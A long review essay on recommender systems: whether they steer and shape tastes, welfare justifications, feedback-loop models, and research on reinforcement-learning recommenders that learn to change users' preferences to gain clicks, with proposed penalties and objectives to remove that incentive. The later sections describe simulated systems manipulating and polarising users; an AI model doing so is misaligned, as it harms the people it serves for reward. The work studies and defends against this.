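Arguments of this kind are older than social feeds. Introna and Nissenbaum's *Shaping the Web* (2000) argued that search engines raise political as well as technical problems because they systematically exclude some sites and give prominence to others, by design or by accident. Most engines showed ten results on the first page. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the argument, *Searching Web Equality*, site owners competed for those ten places, and search companies were reluctant to explain their rules. Introna and Nissenbaum feared that popular, wealthy and powerful sites would overwhelm the rest, contrary to the ideals that had won the web support. They called for full disclosure of the rules and more egalitarian ways of searching.

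This is mainly an argument about objectives. Ranking pages partly by the links to them, as Google did, favours sites that are already well known, and an engineer could choose a different rule. The argument also relies on the steering claim, since a low ranking would do a site little harm if people read every page of results. It doesn't require anyone's preferences to change, because a searcher may want the same things as before and still never find the small site that would have suited her best.

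*Does Google shape what we know?* replies that search engines channel attention but do not shape it, and that users collectively determine the results. This has some force against the shaping claim, since sending people to one page instead of another need not change what they were looking for. It is weaker against the other two claims. The steering claim is about channelling attention, and users determine the results only because engineers decided to count some of their actions, such as linking, as votes. How much diversity is lost is a separate empirical question. Granka (2010), looking back after a decade of changes in search, argued that researchers needed a new way to measure it.

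Defenders of these companies also say that dissatisfied users can leave, so a company that chooses a bad objective will lose money and competition will push it towards a better one. Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that the market would correct search engines. One reason for doubt is that a searcher can't easily miss a site she has never heard of. Competition probably works better for a film service with a monthly fee, because subscribers can tell whether they enjoyed the films. Even there, the argument is only about how good the objective is likely to be. The company still had to choose one, and people who are free to leave may still pick from the top of the list while they stay. The fact that users stay is also weak evidence for or against the claim that the system shapes their preferences, because someone whose tastes have moved towards what the app shows her has less reason to leave.

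### Nudges, editors and shop windows

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) wrote in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* that "any recommendation is a nudging, and any nudging embeds values." A nudge is an arrangement of options that makes some choices more likely without forbidding the others. They point out that "finding good items" is too vague to program. A team must first specify which options the system can draw on, what makes a recommendation good and how to measure success. For a shop, a purchase may be enough. A hotel-booking site that tries to help people decide must take the user's goals into account, which is harder.

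An example from Milano and colleagues shows how a definition can hide a conflict of interest. Online shops often push unpopular products up the list so that less stock goes unsold. Engineers who define a good list as an accurate prediction of the customer's tastes will call this a bias. Milano and colleagues think selling the stock may be a legitimate aim, and that the designers should include it openly in the objective, so that others can weigh it against the customer's interests.

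All of this supports the objective claim, but their article is a review of other people's work and offers less support for the stronger claims. Its introduction assumes that recommender systems "shape user preferences and guide choices". It later argues that a system helps to construct a user's identity instead of tracking an existing one, because other people's behaviour continually alters the user's profile and the system may sort her into categories she would not recognise, such as people who bought a novelty sweater. Both points may well be true of the profile, but separate evidence is needed to show that the person changes along with it. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders can influence who people are, which raises questions about authenticity as well as evidence.

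People usually respond to talk of nudging by saying that every shop window and newspaper is also a selection. This is true, but anyone who says it concedes both the objective claim and the steering claim, because people arrange shop windows expecting the arrangement to make a difference. They are denying that recommender systems are a special case. Milano agrees in one respect, since she describes the systems as "automating some editorial judgements" in a University of Exeter news item.

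Newspapers and shop windows may change people's tastes too, but that does not refute the claim that recommender systems do so. Personalised lists are also harder to scrutinise. Everyone who walks past a shop sees the same window, so a customer or a journalist can point at it and complain, whereas a personalised list may be seen by only one person and can change after every tap. Readers can ask an editor why a story is on the front page, but the engineers who set a reply weight at 5 may not know why a particular post reached a particular person. Personalisation also has benefits, because it can cater to unusual tastes in a way that a shop window can't.

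### The word "recommender"

Mateescu (2026), in *The Baptism of "Recommender Systems"*, argues that the name "recommender systems", which Resnick and Varian gave the field in 1997, presents influence as assistance. People associate recommendations with trust and expertise, so the word makes the software sound like a helpful adviser and draws attention away from its power. Mateescu suggests that "persuasion engines", "attention governors" or "preference shapers" would emphasize other aspects of the technology. He attributes the original term's success partly to the prestige of the journal in which it appeared and partly to its being broad enough to cover several quite different techniques.

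He is probably right that a name can make one description of a technology seem like the natural one, but he gives no evidence that the name affected what engineers built or how much users trusted it. The researchers who adopted the name also did not hide their interest in influence, as the GroupLens team's measure of "predictive utility" shows.

The alternative names have the opposite fault. Anyone who calls a system a "preference shaper" assumes that it shapes preferences before anyone has tested whether it does. "Recommender" at least fits systems that change nobody's tastes, and it still allows for influence, since a friend who recommends a film is usually trying to influence somebody.

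### From choices to welfare

Designers commonly say that their systems estimate what people prefer and use the estimate to recommend good items. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) observe that this description also serves as a moral justification. It implies that recommender systems are good because they make people better off, and that people are better off when they get what they prefer. They call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". In their view, researchers have no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and rely on economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

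The justification assumes that people's choices show what they prefer and that getting what they prefer is good for them. The evening of cooking contests puts both assumptions in doubt. The woman may have tapped the clips only because they were next on the screen. Even if she loves them, whether watching them was good for her depends on how much she cared about learning to cook.

Suppose the shaping claim is true, and the app gave her the taste for contests before satisfying it. The company then can't justify showing her the early clips by pointing to a preference she didn't have until she had watched them. It would need some other reason for thinking the new taste was good for her.

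Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare*, argue that machine learning in general still aims by default for accurate prediction, even though nobody has shown why this should improve people's collective well-being. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) applies the point to suggestions about where to go. It warns that a system which ranks places by revealed preferences inherits the biases in people's choices and may amplify them through feedback loops. It proposes that when a suggestion seems unlikely to leave the user better off, the system should make a safer one or none at all, and let her choose for herself. A company that earns money from each visit or booking has an obvious reason not to build such a system.

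Khosrowi and Beck criticize the justification, and a poor justification doesn't show that users are worse off. The job study also suggests that the gap can sometimes be filled. Bied and colleagues stated what they meant by a jobseeker's welfare, derived a ranking from it and tested parts of the model against what people did. Their task was easier than most, because the goal was fairly clear and they could estimate the chance of reaching it. It is hard to imagine an equally convincing formula for the welfare of someone browsing a social feed.

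In most cases, people would surely rather have their recommendations than a random selection, as Rich's trial of Grundy suggested in 1979. Engineers sometimes point this out in reply to this sort of criticism, but it doesn't contradict any of the three claims. Even if posts A and B are both far better than a random post, someone still has to decide which goes first. The reply does count against the cruder charge that these systems ignore what users want, though a random selection is a very low standard. A fairer test would compare the recommendations with a chronological feed, a list the user had drawn up in advance, or no recommendations at all. If someone turns off a video app's suggestions because they keep her watching too long, those suggestions might still be better than a random selection in every respect except the one she cares about.

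## Models in which tastes and rankings change each other

After the woman's two hours of cooking contests, the app will probably show her more of them the next day. If she watches those too, it will show her still more. The feedback loop can produce this pattern in two ways, and only the second would support the shaping claim. Her taste may stay the same while the company's estimate of it narrows, because the app stops showing her the videos that would correct the estimate. Or her taste may shift towards contests, and the estimate follows.

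A log of her clicks isn't always enough to distinguish the two. In an invented example, the app shows her 20 videos a week for three weeks, and she taps 10 each week.

| Week | Contest clips tapped | Lessons tapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |

Two different histories could have produced exactly this log. In the first, she taps half of whatever she sees, and the app has raised the number of contest clips from 10 to 16 and then to 18. In the second, the app shows ten clips of each kind every week, and her tap rate has risen from 50 to 80 to 90 per cent for contests and fallen from 50 to 20 to 10 per cent for lessons.

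A company that also records what it showed her can tell these two explanations apart. But even a rising tap rate doesn't prove her taste has changed. The app may have got better at finding the kind of contest she always liked, or she may be finding out what she likes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who infer their own preferences from what they have consumed. In that model, a provider can speed up or slow down this learning by choosing which goods they experience together. Her choices and her beliefs about her taste would then change, even though what she would enjoy stayed the same.

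### When only the estimate narrows

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the loop with fixed tastes. Each simulated community had 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. An item's value to a user never changed, and the user knew most of that value in advance. At each step, a user picked one item she hadn't picked before, based on how good it looked to her and how high it was listed. The researchers compared four common types of recommender, including one that ranked items by popularity, with a random list and an ideal list that ranked items by their true value to the user.

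The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users picked divided by the number that at least one of them picked. Two users who each picked ten items, five of them in common, score 5/15, or about 0.33. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should often pick the same things, so the researchers used the overlap under the ideal list as their benchmark.

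When each recommender was trained only once, users' choices overlapped slightly more than in the benchmark, then returned to the benchmark level. When the recommenders were retrained at every step on all the data so far, all but the random one raised the overlap above the benchmark. The excess kept growing, with no corresponding gain in value to users. Users whose choices had moved closest to a neighbour's also tended to get less value from their items.

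All this happened even though the simulation kept everyone's tastes constant, so narrower consumption alone is not evidence of narrower taste.

The result depends partly on how Chaney and colleagues measured it. They paired each user with whoever the recommender rated as most similar, and these pairs could change each time it was retrained. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that pairing users by their true preferences would be just as reasonable and gives different results. However, Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, and every recommender except the random one still made users more alike than the ideal list did. The finding about the whole population therefore seems more reliable than the finding about users the recommender rated as similar.

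The model's result may still not carry over to a real service. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations moved plays from a few very popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones.

### A rule for moving tastes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied what happens if people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. In slightly altered notation, their rule for a person's taste after one recommendation is:

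new u ∝ u + η(u · v)v

Here u is a list of numbers describing the person's taste, one for each attribute of the items, and v describes the recommended item in the same way. Her *affinity* for the item is the dot product u · v, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It runs from −1 for complete dislike to 1 for a perfect match. The step size η (eta) is a positive number that sets how far one recommendation moves her taste. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to" and here indicates that, after the addition, the rule rescales the list so that the squares of its numbers again add up to 1.

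Suppose the woman's taste is u = (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is for contests and the second for lessons. The app shows her a pure contest clip, v = (1, 0), and η is 0.5. Her affinity for the clip is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80. The rule adds 0.5 × 0.80 × (1, 0) = (0.4, 0) to her taste, which makes (1.2, 0.6). The squares of these numbers add up to 1.8, so the rule divides both by √1.8, or about 1.34, and her new taste is (0.89, 0.45). Her affinity for the clip has risen from 0.80 to 0.89. After a second showing, her taste is (0.95, 0.32) and her affinity is 0.95.

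Her number for lessons fell from 0.60 to 0.45 to 0.32, although the app showed her no lessons that might have put her off. The rescaling caused this drop because it treats taste as something like a fixed amount to divide among interests. A real person might come to love contests without caring any less about lessons.

Each showing divides the ratio of her second number to her first by 1 + η, here 1.5, so the ratio goes from 0.75 to 0.50 to 0.33 and approaches zero. The same happens from any starting point with a positive affinity. If her affinity for a clip starts at only 0.1, it passes 0.95 on the ninth showing. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that getting high ratings is nearly trivial under this rule, because the system only needs to find something the person mildly likes and keep recommending it. Her high ratings would then be weak evidence of how well the system had estimated her preferences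 when she arrived.

If her affinity is negative, the same rule makes it more negative. An affinity that starts at −0.80 moves to −0.89 and then to −0.95. If her affinity is exactly zero, it stays there however often she sees the item, so under this rule a system can strengthen a taste but can't create one from complete indifference.

Earlier work with this rule had shown that a population tends to split towards two opposite poles when everyone receives the same content. With personalised recommendations, everyone whose taste lies near a given item can instead move towards that item, and the small differences between them disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*. If an app offers a dozen kinds of food video, a thousand people with slightly different tastes in food videos could end up with a dozen tastes between them.

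They also asked how a system could avoid changing people's tastes at all. Always showing the item closest to someone's taste fails because her taste gradually moves to match the item. A random mixture of items can work. For the woman at (0.8, 0.6), the app could choose with equal probability between the contest clip (1, 0) and a mostly instructional clip (0.28, 0.96). Her affinity for each is 0.80, they lie on opposite sides of her taste, and their pulls cancel out on average. The proof requires a suitable range of items and a step size that shrinks over time, as if people became less impressionable. The method also requires knowledge of her original taste, which the system can infer only by making recommendations, each of which may change her taste a little.

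### Runaway interest

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) drops the fixed budget and models a person's interest in each item as a separate number with no upper or lower limit. It calls her interests *degenerate* if they can end up arbitrarily far from where they began. The paper also distinguishes echo chambers from filter bubbles, which people often confuse. It uses "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest and "filter bubble" for the limited selection that the system shows her.

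The simplest version of their model has one item, shown again and again:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

The constant b is a steady drift, which can be set to zero here, and k determines how the person reacts to her existing interest. If k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to about 117 after 50 showings. If k is −0.1, it shrinks to about 0.005. The recommender does the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes from the sign of k.

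Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user with runaway interests and five recommenders, each choosing 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changed her interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it changed her interest by the same amount in the other direction. One recommender chose at random. Two were bandit algorithms, which learn from the response to each recommendation and must balance *exploring* unfamiliar items against *exploiting* known favourites. An "oracle" was given her exact current interests, and an "optimal oracle" was given the items that would change her interests fastest.

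The user's interests drifted under all five recommenders. They drifted fastest under the optimal oracle, then under the oracle and the two bandits, and slowest by far under random choice. In this model the recommender controls how fast interests drift but doesn't cause the drift, and interests drift faster when the recommender knows the user better.

Randomness only partly remedied the drift. Small errors in the oracle's knowledge sped it up, because they sometimes turned up items that were even more self-reinforcing than the user's existing favourites. Larger errors slowed it down. Adding new items at a steady rate stopped the drift under random choice and both bandits, but not under either oracle. To stop the drift, the system has to limit how often anyone sees the same item.

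Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object to models that predict unlimited interest, since nobody's liking for a type of video grows for ever. The objection has some merit, but Jiang and colleagues show that their own results also hold on a bounded scale, where a degenerate interest moves towards the end of the scale instead of towards infinity. A harder problem, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, is that interests are hidden. Anyone looking for degeneracy in real users therefore needs a good proxy for interest, and clicks may be a poor one.

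### Familiarity, surprise and boredom

Curmei and colleagues argue that modellers should start with effects that psychologists have found in people and turn them into equations, as they have done for three.

*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In their equation, each showing moves the person's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards the item, whether or not she liked it. *Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of satisfaction to return to its usual level, so their equation moves her taste a fixed fraction of the way back to a baseline, whatever the system shows her. The table compares these rules with Dean and Morgenstern's for one person who sees the same item ten times. All three rules use a step size of 0.1, and the baseline affinity is zero.

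| Rule | Affinity if she starts at 0.60 | Affinity if she starts at −0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Morgenstern's rule | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Mere exposure | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Hedonic adaptation | 0.21 | −0.21 |

Depending on the rule, repeated exposure makes someone who dislikes an item hate it, like it or stop caring about it. The arithmetic is correct under every rule, so a critic who wants to show that feeds radicalise people can choose the first, and a company that wants to show that its feed's effects wear off can choose the last. Neither result is evidence about how people actually respond to exposure.

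*Operant conditioning*, the third effect, is the tendency to repeat behaviour that brings rewards. Curmei and colleagues assume that a person compares each item with what she has come to expect. A pleasant surprise moves her taste towards the item, and a disappointment moves it away. When they combined this rule with a recommender that always picked the top-scoring item, the simulated user went through cycles. She liked an item more than she expected, so her taste for it grew and the recommender kept choosing it. Her expectations then rose to match, and a small random disappointment began to reduce her taste for it. The recommender kept offering the item, and each showing disappointed her further. She ended up bored with almost everything until her expectations had fallen far enough for an item to surprise her pleasantly again.

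Boredom therefore arises in this model without a separate rule for it. It makes the loop correct itself, at least for a while, whereas under Dean and Morgenstern's rule liking only strengthens itself. But the researchers knew of no psychological experiment that had found such cycles, and they suggest that the equation may be wrong. They also acknowledge that they need an extra assumption to turn conditioning, a theory about behaviour, into a theory about preferences.

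In another simulation, they built a recommender that offered only items in the direction the user's taste already seemed to be moving. With users who followed the mere-exposure rule, it beat a standard recommender on both average ratings and the variety of items consumed. It did so by leading users' tastes round in circles. This is a problem for anyone who monitors these systems, because a company could accurately report higher engagement and greater diversity that its system had achieved by changing its users.

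### Forecasts that help make themselves true

When an app predicts that someone will watch contests, it shows her contests, so the prediction can affect what she watches, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. This is an example of *performative prediction*, in which acting on a prediction changes the data later used to check it, and which Dean and Morgenstern trace to work by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020.

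Suppose the woman would tap 20 per cent of contest clips if she rarely saw any, but seeing more of them makes her keener. The app shows her more clips when it forecasts a higher tap rate, so her actual tap rate is 0.2 + 0.6f, where f is the forecast. If the app starts with a forecast of 80 per cent, she taps 68 per cent. The company retrains the model, which now forecasts 68 per cent, and she taps 61 per cent. After another retraining she taps 56 per cent, and forecast and behaviour eventually meet at 50 per cent. The forecast is then exactly right and would pass any test of accuracy, even though her tap rate is two and a half times what it would be if she rarely saw the clips.

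Acting on a correct forecast can also make the next one wrong. If a music service correctly predicts that someone will love a song, then plays it until she can't stand it, its next prediction of how much she likes the song will be too high.

Much of the research on performative prediction assumes that people respond only to the current model, but their tastes probably also depend on earlier ones. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analysed a bandit algorithm that treats tastes as fixed, even though its users' tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. They replaced the random sequence of recommendations and responses with an equation for its average movement, and used it to work out where the users' tastes and the algorithm would settle.

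Under some conditions, the algorithm learned people's preferences despite its mistaken assumption. But its balance between exploring and exploiting strongly affected which preferences people ended up with, and algorithms that exploited more could polarise those preferences. So even if an algorithm's final estimate of people's preferences is accurate, the algorithm may have strongly influenced them.

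### When accuracy makes things worse

The economist Samsun Knight's model, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, combines self-fulfilling forecasts with boredom. Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that enjoyment of a style rises with exposure at first, then falls as the style becomes stale. Low engagement with an unfamiliar genre can therefore mean either that the music is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough of it, and the data look the same in both cases.

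A platform can go wrong here even if it fully understands the inverted U. Companies generally test changes for weeks or months, while a taste for a genre may take years to develop, so a myopic system never sees the benefit of showing people unfamiliar music. (Whether a system that planned further ahead would treat them better is a separate question.)

A platform can also mistake familiarity for quality. It then reaches what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are highly accurate as long as its behavior stays the same. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes one such trap, called straddling. The system plays a good item until listeners are tired of it, switches to a poor one just long enough to confirm that it is poor, and then goes back. It never collects evidence that a rest would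 have restored listeners' enjoyment of the good item.

In this model, moderate prediction errors can increase long-run enjoyment, because people hear overplayed favourites less often and have a chance to develop a taste for unfamiliar styles. Too much error reduces enjoyment because the recommendations are then poor. Jiang and colleagues found nearly the reverse for small errors, which made their simulated user's interests drift faster. The results don't contradict each other, because the models differ in how repetition affects people and in what counts as a bad outcome. But they do suggest that "add some randomness" isn't safe general advice.

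Knight illustrates the argument with hip-hop. An algorithm in 1978 would have tested it on disco and funk listeners, recorded low engagement and stopped promoting it. This is plausible, but human gatekeepers also ignored hip-hop for years, and it spread anyway, partly through block parties. People still hear music from friends, in shops and at parties, so a model in which a single curator controls all exposure probably exaggerates how completely a genre can disappear.

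### What people's responses have been measured to be

Knight's study had no human participants. Dolan reports that he checked his proofs with a thousand simulated trials, which can reveal a mistake in the mathematics but can't show that listeners behave as the equations describe. The same limit applies to the other models. They establish that a system could change people's tastes without anyone intending it. They also identify the quantities that matter, above all whether repetition increases or decreases liking and how quickly, but they can't supply the values.

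Chaney and colleagues based one of their numbers on observation, the rate at which clicks fall as an item moves down a list. That rate measures choice, so it supports the steering claim. The best measurements of taste are in the experiments that Curmei and colleagues reviewed. In one, people rated the proportions of invented products, and each additional exposure raised their ratings by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03 points.

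Other experiments found that liking declined with exposure. Students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale over three days. Happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings, and happiness with a song fell by 15 points between the ten-second and one-minute marks. So people can come to like something more or grow bored with it, depending on the material and the circumstances.

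These figures can't be put directly into the equations. The mere-exposure equation requires a rise to cover a constant percentage of the distance to the top of the scale, but a rise of 0.2 covers about 7 per cent of that distance from the middle of a 7-point scale and 20 per cent from a rating of 6. The step size of 0.1 in Curmei and colleagues' simulations is a reasonable guess, and they did not test their models on data from a working platform.

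Platform data often do not measure how fast tastes change. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), for example, reports that people were consistently more likely to click on articles that were less diverse and repeated what they had already seen, which shows only what they tended to choose during the experiment. The rates that Knight's model needs are even harder to obtain because they concern years of listening, while the exposures in the song and painting experiments lasted about a minute.

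## Whether a system trained for the long run gains by changing its users

In most of the models described so far, people's tastes changed as a by-product of recommendations that suited them at the time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that software rewarded for clicks can gain more by changing a user's preferences, so that her clicks become easier to predict, than by showing her what she already likes. He thought people with extreme political views were especially predictable, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the results.

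We can partly calculate whether a system would gain by changing users in this way. It is harder to show that training would find such a strategy, and harder still to show that any company's system has used one. A feed full of extreme politics wouldn't prove that a system had done this, because extreme posts may simply get more clicks today. For Russell's claim to be true, a system must show some posts because of how they will change what the user clicks later.

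### Losing a click now to gain several later

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. At each step the software receives a description of the current situation, called the *state*. It then takes an action, such as recommending a video, and gets a reward, such as 1 for a click. Training adjusts the software's *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each state, to increase the total reward over many steps.

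In an invented example, a recommender can show a woman a knife lesson or a clip from a cooking contest. She taps the lesson 60 per cent of the time, however often she sees it. She has only a 20 per cent chance of tapping the first contest clip, but it turns her into a fan, and she then taps 90 per cent of the contest clips she sees.

| Steps counted | Lessons throughout | Contest clips throughout |
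|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 26.3 |

A *myopic system*, which maximises only the immediate response, shows her the lesson. A *long-horizon system*, which maximises the total response over many future interactions, shows her the contest clip if its total covers at least three steps. Engineers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a constant factor for each step of delay. With this discounting over an unlimited future, the system shows her the contest clip whenever the factor is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

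The contest strategy would earn less than lessons over three steps if the first contest clip made more than one user in nine leave the app. Over thirty steps, it could lose almost a third of users at the start and still earn more.

This arithmetic doesn't make the change a bad one. A piano teacher who begins with dull scales also accepts a worse start for a better result later, and a long-horizon music service might give listeners time to develop a taste for an unfamiliar style, which Knight's myopic platform never would. But the 0.9 measures only clicks, so it doesn't show whether the woman was glad of her new hobby.

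### Simulations in which the investment paid

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a recommender can become more accurate either by predicting its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. An incentive to change users may be present but *hidden*, meaning that the training method gives the recommender no way to learn that changing them would improve its accuracy. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when a change in the training method would reveal this incentive.

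One of their tests was a repeated game in which a program played against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lost a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, so it should always have defected. With simple training, it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for points later, although they were still set to count only the current round.

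The researchers next simulated a news service. A small neural network learned to predict which type of article each type of user would click, without planning ahead. The simulation assumed that users who liked the top article came back more often and that seeing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, so interests were bound to change. When the researchers added population-based training, accuracy rose sooner, and users' interests moved faster and further. But when compared at equal accuracy, interests moved more with population-based training only above 60 per cent accuracy, so weaker predictors apparently couldn't exploit the incentive to change users.

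The mix of users also changed faster, and one type of user usually dominated the service after a few hundred steps. A change in the mix can raise accuracy even if nobody's taste changes, because the less predictable users leave. On a real platform, a researcher who compared this year's average user with last year's could easily mistake these departures for a change in preferences.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking either of the others. Four other users ranged from moderate left to strong right. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed that articles from the opposing side made users more partisan,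 and so more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance. They based this rule loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

They used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward from each action in each state. For roughly the first quarter of a session with left-wing users, the trained system tested their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and on partisan users who were not in its training. It showed the centrist mostly centrist articles, because the simulation offered no way to make him more partisan.

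Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article lost about 0.3 clicks, so showing him seven would lose about two. If those seven pushed him all the way to the ceiling, he would click about five more articles over the final fifteen recommendations. The recommender had no explicit representation of his opinions and didn't need one, because it only had to learn that one sequence of articles got more clicks than another.

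Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system *exploits* user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition makes Russell's claim precise, and it distinguishes showing extreme content because it gets clicks now from showing it because it changes what the user will click on later. The test works only in simulation, because nobody can make a real person's preferences immune to recommendations.

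A much cruder policy earned about as much. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept converging on the manipulative policy when a nearly equal alternative existed. It is also mildly encouraging, since it suggests a company could give up this kind of manipulation at little cost. (The crude policy would still have shown a partisan about three opposing articles by chance, so it wasn't entirely innocent.)

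The result depends heavily on assumptions about users' psychology. If opposing articles had made users more moderate, showing a left-wing reader a series of right-wing articles would have been a poor strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment was highly abstract and reveals little about how tampering would look on a real service. Sparr's *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) extended the idea to deliberate manipulation by rewarding agents for polarising or depolarising users. He likewise says he is not trying to prove that this is happening now, or even that current methods make it possible.

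### Measuring change against a baseline

Before releasing a recommender trained for the long run, a company could try to estimate how it might change people's tastes. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do so in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had shown people and which items those people had picked. The network predicted each next choice by first estimating the person's current preferences. They could then use the network to simulate how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody had yet used.

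They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Each user's preference was an angle that started near 130 degrees. Users adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy more easily, while still giving some weight to their current ones. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could earn more by moving them there.

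To decide which changes in a user's tastes to penalise, the researchers needed a *baseline*, an account of what her tastes would otherwise have been. They used two baselines, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed if a recommender had shown her random items, which they called "natural preference shifts". They then asked how much she would have valued the recommended items if her tastes had followed the baseline. A system that has changed her tastes a great deal can score well by her current tastes but badly by the baseline.

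The table gives average total values from their simulation, when the researchers had full knowledge of how users' preferences worked.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by showing people items they would not have valued when they arrived. The penalty reversed this but also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe that reduction as slight, but few companies would consider it so.

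The researchers repeated the exercise with the learned model in place of full knowledge. The model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised system's combined score at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model might therefore detect that a system was harmful but underestimate the harm.

The choice of baseline decides what counts as a change. Suppose that after a month on the app the woman values a contest clip at 0.9. She would have valued it at 0.3 with her starting tastes, and at 0.7 after a month of random videos. The app has raised the clip's value by 0.6 measured against the first baseline and by 0.2 against the second. Measuring against her starting tastes makes every change look suspicious, including one she worked for, such as learning to enjoy cooking. Measuring against random videos allows for some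 change, but a month of them is hardly a natural experience. In the simulation, random items moved people's preferences in the opposite direction from the other recommenders, so this baseline wasn't neutral.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that both baselines are crude, and they combined them partly to hedge against choosing the wrong one. A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), looked for a better standard by comparing eight natural definitions of what it would mean for AI to serve people whose preferences can change. Each definition either could permit undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Better estimates of people's tastes would not solve this problem, because someone would still have to decide which changes are objectionable.

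### Removing the motive

Making a system myopic, so that it counts only the next click, may be a simpler remedy, but such a system can still change its users' tastes. It can't gain by investing in later clicks, which rules out the trade-off in the worked example. If the contest clip had earned 0.7 from the start, though, and still turned the woman into a fan, a myopic system would have shown it immediately and changed her taste just the same. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic recommender also moved users away from their starting preferences, though less than the long-horizon one did.

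Myopia is also harder to achieve than it sounds, as the repeated game showed. Even without population-based training, Q-learning that gave no weight to the future kept cooperating in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues displayed, because the program's present move was correlated with its previous one. A company might also do something like population-based training without realizing it. If its engineers train several myopic rankers and keep whichever brings the most users back after a month, they are selecting for long-term effects that no single ranker was trained to produce. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from the later effects of its own actions. The rotation worked in their simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

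In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to keep long-term planning while removing the reward for changing people's tastes. They call something *delicate* if designers can't easily say what a good outcome would be and deliberate influence could do harm. Their method scores each action as if it had no effect on the delicate thing. In the worked example, the system would score a contest clip as if it left the woman's taste unchanged. Showing one clip and then returning to lessons would score 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4 over three steps, against 1.8 for lessons throughout, so the system would show lessons.

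In another of their examples, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person in. A robot trained with the new objective takes the long path, but uses the short one if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, a recommender could respond to a taste that changed for other reasons without any incentive to cause the change.

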